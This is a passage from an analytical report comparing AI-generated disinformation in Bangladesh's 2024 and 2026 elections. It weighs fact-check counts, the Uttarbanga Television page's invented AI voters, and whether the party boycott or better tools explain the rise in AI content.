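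These networks seem to contradict the CQS study, which found slightly more items against the Awami League than against the opposition. Rumor Scanner's figures for the first half of 2024 are consistent with the study, with 216 false claims about the Awami League, more than about any other party (UNB, 2024). Yet Prothom Alo wrote that disinformation before the election had mostly targeted the BNP. Both can be true, because the fact-checkers counted distinct claims and the networks repeated the same messages many times. Dismislab's stock comments appeared an average of about 45 times each. The NDI/IRI mission found a similar imbalance in a small sample of 387 offensive posts. The BNP's side posted more, but the Awami League's posts drew five times as much engagement.

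### Were ordinary fakes enough?

A simpler explanation is that people who wanted to deceive voters did not need AI, so they had little reason to spend time on a good deepfake. A recut video or a forged photocard takes little skill, and the CQS study found that such material dominated the campaign. People had also faked three other candidates' withdrawals without AI. The comment network was even cruder. According to Aman and colleagues, it seems to have chosen posts by searching for keywords, including the Bengali letters for "EC" (Election Commission). It flooded an article about colour printers with political comments because the same letters appeared in a technical abbreviation.

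Cost is a weaker explanation, since the commercial tools were cheap. Inexperience may have mattered more. Chowdhury had told Parkin that deepfakes were at an experimental stage, which would have limited their number with or without a boycott.

Evidence from other countries also favours these simpler explanations. Meta's report for early 2024 described six covert networks. Across them, investigators had seen AI-made profile pictures and text, but not realistic AI media of politicians "as a broader trend", in Bangladesh or anywhere else. In India, where the main parties did compete, the AI share of BOOM's election fact-checks was more than double the CQS figure, as the boycott explanation would predict. But most of those items were voice clones, and the CQS study counted no separate audio. Without the voice clones, India's share falls to 1.2%, below Bangladesh's. Some of the clones came with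 video, so the fairest figure for India lies between 1.2% and the full share. The boycott may have reduced the number of deepfakes in Bangladesh, but the number would probably have been small anyway.

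## The February 2026 election as a test of the boycott explanation

If deepfakes were rare in January 2024 because the BNP's absence left little to compete for, Bangladesh's contested election on 12 February 2026 should have had many more.

A student-led uprising drove Sheikh Hasina from power in August 2024, and an interim government under Muhammad Yunus took over. In May 2025 it banned all activities of the Awami League, and the Election Commission suspended the party's registration. The main contenders were now the BNP, led by Tarique Rahman, and an alliance headed by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) cited a survey that showed a tight race between them, but the BNP won about 210 of the 299 seats contested. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) described the election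 as the first genuinely competitive one since 2008.

As in 2024, a major party was missing from the election and its supporters called for a boycott. TikTok posts with Awami League hashtags had drawn about 183 million views by election day. But voters had a real choice of government, which they had lacked two years earlier.

### How much AI content there was

The closest match to the CQS study is Raso's (2026) count for Dismislab, *2026 election misinformation trends*. Raso gathered fact-check reports from nine organisations, including all four that the CQS researchers had used, and counted each false claim once. Between 11 December 2025, when the Election Commission announced the schedule, and 20 February 2026, the nine organisations debunked 1,185 political falsehoods. Of these, 528 directly concerned the election, and around 12% of those 528 (about 63) involved AI, compared with 1.9% in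 the CQS study.

These figures overstate the increase somewhat. Raso included anything generated or altered with AI, such as rally crowds and invented voters, while the CQS researchers counted only deepfakes. Nine organisations also catch more items than four, though this should affect the number of AI items more than their share. FactWatch's own tally avoids the second problem. FactWatch's research coordinator, Zulker Naeen, reported in Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026) that the organisation had debunked 94 items, 16% of them AI-generated. That is about 15 from one organisation, compared with three from four organisations in 2024.

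The Daily Star looked at Facebook directly instead of relying on fact-checks. Its reporters listed 615 pages, profiles and groups they thought likely to spread disinformation or hate speech. *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters* (Bubun and Ayon, 2026) describes 97 AI items that 19 of these accounts posted between 14 December and 14 January. The weekly number rose from 9 to 33 over the month. The reporters checked the items by eye and with DeepFake-O-Meter, a detection tool from the University at Buffalo, which rated 91 of them at least 88% likely to be AI-generated. They did not claim to have found everything, and because they collected only AI content, the 97 items cannot be used to calculate a share. The newspaper's wider study of the same watchlist, reprinted in Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026), found 58 AI items among 220 disinformation posts, but this high share partly reflects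 the choice of accounts.

| Count | Period | Items examined | AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQS study | 15 Nov 2023 to 7 Jan 2024 | 157 debunked by four organisations | 3 (1.9%), deepfakes only |
| Raso, election only | 11 Dec 2025 to 20 Feb 2026 | 528 debunked by nine organisations | About 63 (12%) |
| Raso, all politics | Same | 1,185 debunked by nine organisations | 150 (13%) |
| FactWatch | 11 Dec 2025 to 17 Feb 2026 | 94 debunked by FactWatch | About 15 (16%) |
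| The Daily Star | Mid-Dec 2025 to mid-Jan 2026 | 220 posts from watched accounts | 58 (26%) |

Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) cites another study, which drew 72 AI cases from fact-checks published between December and February. Of these, 47 targeted the BNP and 13 targeted Jamaat. This study also started from AI cases, so it gives no overall total to compare them with. The cases include 20 fake quotes, many on photocards altered with AI, which another researcher might have classed as ordinary forgeries.

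Fact-checkers examined only a small part of what circulated. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Islam and Abrar collected everything that 21 Facebook pages and profiles known for AI videos posted in the first half of January 2026. They found 576 AI videos on Facebook and more than 200 on the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts, some of them duplicates. AI labels were missing from 60% of the Facebook videos and all 50 of the TikTok videos. Many were party propaganda with an invented speaker and no factual claim a fact-checker could test.

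### The Uttarbanga Television page

The Facebook page Uttarbanga Television was the most successful publisher of such videos in The Daily Star's sample. Rabbi's *They look like voters. They’re AI* (2026), citing a Dismislab investigation, reports that the page opened in October 2021 as Human Help and changed its name three times by July 2022. Seven administrators ran it from Bangladesh. Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh’s politics* adds that it once posted charity appeals and motivational content.

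On 15 December 2025, four days after the election schedule came out, the page posted its first AI political video, in which an elderly woman promised to vote for Jamaat. Four more AI-generated voters had appeared by the next morning. Dismislab eventually counted 35 videos, most of which imitated short street interviews. The speakers praised Jamaat or attacked the BNP, and many asked viewers to vote for the scales, Jamaat's ballot symbol.

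The most popular clip lasted 28 seconds and drew more than 8 million views. It shows a fruit seller beside his cart criticising the BNP. Behind him, an autorickshaw changes into an impossible shape, and the lettering on a signboard looks Bengali but means nothing. Dismislab also checked the clip with SynthID and found an invisible watermark that some of Google's AI tools add to their output.

Another video, from 8 January, passed 1.6 million views and showed a man saying that "we Hindus" would vote for the scales. Hindu support would have been valuable to an Islamist party whose opponents portrayed it as a threat to Hindus. A video two days later showed a woman with one arm missing, who said that BNP leaders had taken her money for a disability allowance card and then threatened her. Reporters noted in Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*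 that she closely resembled Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013. The Dissent, a digital investigative outlet, concluded that the video's maker had apparently used Rikta's image.

Bubun and Ayon found that 14 of the page's videos attracted over 1.06 million reactions, comments and shares within a day of posting, about 64% of the total for all 97 items in their sample. Whoever replied for the page told them that it had no political ties and wanted to present the "truth", but avoided direct questions about whether its videos were authentic.

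Many commenters praised the speakers as if they were real. This is weak evidence that the videos persuaded people, because Bubun and Ayon suspected that many approving comments under a similar video came from bots. Prothom Alo noted that no one had researched what percentage of viewers believed these videos.

An invented voter is harder to expose than a fake of a known politician. When a video attributes made-up words to Tarique Rahman, he can deny them and a reporter can look for the original footage. The fruit seller does not exist, so no one can ask him whether he said it. The deception lies in presenting him as a real voter, since plenty of real people share his opinion of the BNP. As with other fully synthetic videos, there is no source footage to find, and SynthID recognises only material from Google's tools.

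Dozens of invented voters also have a different effect from a fake of a politician, which damages one person. They make a party look popular among groups it may be struggling to win over. Like the "World News" clip of 2023, most of these videos are not deepfakes in the strict sense, although the one that used Rikta's likeness comes close. Some of the growth in AI content was therefore of a kind that Sumon Rahman's remark about deepfakes in 2024 did not cover.

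Fakes of real people also circulated. Global Voices described a video in which Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad seemed to endorse Hasina as the legitimate leader. FactWatch identified a fake image of the student leader Shadik Kayem having tea with the alleged killer of Osman Hadi, an activist and prospective candidate whose shooting in December caused a political crisis.

### Competition or better tools?

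The best evidence for the boycott explanation is that the two parties with a chance of governing, the BNP and Jamaat, were each other's main targets. In Bubun and Ayon's sample, all 27 AI items against the BNP came from accounts that supported Jamaat, and 24 of the 26 against Jamaat came from accounts that supported the BNP.

The Awami League's absence also allows a comparison within the same election, when everyone had access to the same tools. According to the figures in Dawn, accounts aligned with Jamaat or the BNP used AI in 44 of their 134 disinformation posts (33%), while accounts aligned with the Awami League used it in 14 of 78 (18%). The gap is in the direction that the boycott explanation predicts, but it may not be reliable, because the sample is small and the reporters judged each account's allegiance from its recent posts. Awami League supporters also still made AI content even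 though their party could not stand, and much of it was aimed at the interim government and the student leaders who had helped to remove Hasina.

The technology had also changed by mid-2025, when Google's Veo 3 could produce an entire street scene with a speaking character from a typed description, rather than only animate a photograph or a stock presenter. The Daily Star's *AI dominates pre-election campaigns in Bangladesh* reported that Dismislab had reviewed 70 AI campaign videos from 11 days that June. Many were made with Veo 3, and together the 70 had over 23 million views. The people behind one page told Toma that party supporters had started making the videos on their own, without central direction. Supporters of rival parties soon copied them. Such a campaign had once needed investment, which Sumon Rahman thought was lacking in 2024, but volunteers could now run one.

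AI fakes also spread on subjects other than elections. Raso (2026), in *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines, and unfamiliar actors*, reviewed the 5,706 reports that the same nine organisations published in 2025. The reports covered 4,131 distinct false items, compared with 3,167 in 2024. AI was used in 417 of the 2025 items, or 10%. Nearly 58% of all the items were about politics, but people also made AI images of a military jet crash in July, an earthquake in November, and the conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. Raso gave no AI share for 2024, so the review cannot show how quickly AI use grew. But 10% across all subjects is not much lower than the 12% among election falsehoods, which suggests that the election added little to the share.

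Competition did not increase every kind of deepfake. On polling day in 2026, AI videos falsely announced the withdrawal of at least two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari. Fact-checkers had documented the same number of such cases in 2024. Forgers short of time seem to have preferred simpler methods. Raso counted 95 election falsehoods in the 48 hours before polling, the sharpest surge of the campaign, but only 11 political AI items.

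The boycott explanation predicts the increase in AI content, but better tools would also lead us to expect it. Competition and technology both changed between the two elections, so comparing the elections cannot separate the effect of competition from that of better tools. Separating them would require a contested election with the old tools or a boycotted one with the new tools. India's 2024 election is the closest example of the first, and deceptive deepfakes were scarce there despite real competition. Most likely, better tools made the increase possible, while competition had more influence on who used them and against whom.

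### Sumon Rahman's later statements

Sumon Rahman commented several times before the vote without returning to the boycott explanation. In Dhaka on 2 November 2025, the research organisation Digitally Right presented a study of election disinformation. According to DigiBangla Tech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025), Rahman told the audience that Facebook and YouTube had to be accountable and that the government should bring them under regulatory oversight. He doubted that it could, because it lacked "the leverage to influence these platforms" after the previous government's misuse of such powers. The oversight he called for would cover Meta, which helps fund FactWatch.

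The EU Election Observation Mission later partly supported this complaint. Only TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission. Meta had no dedicated election centre when the campaign began and worked with just three fact-checking organisations, although Facebook was the campaign's main online platform.

Later that autumn, Rahman told The Business Standard that voters without the means to verify what they saw could not make informed decisions, and that "those who do have the tools are also struggling". The Daily Star's experience only partly supports this. DeepFake-O-Meter gave high scores to nearly all the items the newspaper's reporters tested, but rated one image 31% likely to be AI-generated when they were sure it was.

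In January 2026 Rahman told Islam and Abrar that AI videos would "undoubtedly impact voters", since most people lacked AI literacy and readily believed bad things about their opponents. On the eve of the vote, Rahman named swing voters as the key target in Dawn, a change of emphasis from 2024. Rahman's earlier argument centred on confirmation bias, which works on people who have already taken a side, and swing voters have weaker beliefs to confirm. The newer argument fits the Uttarbanga Television videos better, because their makers offered undecided viewers people like themselves to imitate. The Dawn comment is Rahman's last known public comment on the subject, and Naeen provided FactWatch's analysis after the election.

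### The turnout prediction

Rahman had also told The Business Standard that "voter turnout will decrease". Official turnout rose from 41.8% in January 2024 (bdnews24, *Voter turnout was 41.8% at polls, says CEC*, 2024) to 59.44% in February 2026 (BSS, *59.44pc voter turnout in JS poll, referendum*, 2026).

This rules out a fall from the 2024 level, but Rahman did not name a baseline. The more sensible reading is that fewer people would vote than would have without AI content, and official totals cannot test that. Turnout was likely to rise anyway once the BNP took part. Jago News reported that election officials credited better law and order and preparation for the turnout. AI could have kept some voters away while these other changes brought in many more.

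The contested 2008 election is no better as a baseline. Turnout was 87%, according to Netra News' *Vote counting begins*, but the Awami League was on the ballot. Many of its supporters may have stayed at home in 2026 because the party wasn't on the ballot or because it had called for a boycott.

The content of the videos also gives little reason to expect a large drop in turnout. Uttarbanga Television's invented voters asked people to vote for Jamaat, which would raise turnout if it had any effect. False reports of violence and seized ballot boxes were more likely to frighten people away. Raso found that forgers often made these from old footage and recordings of security drills.
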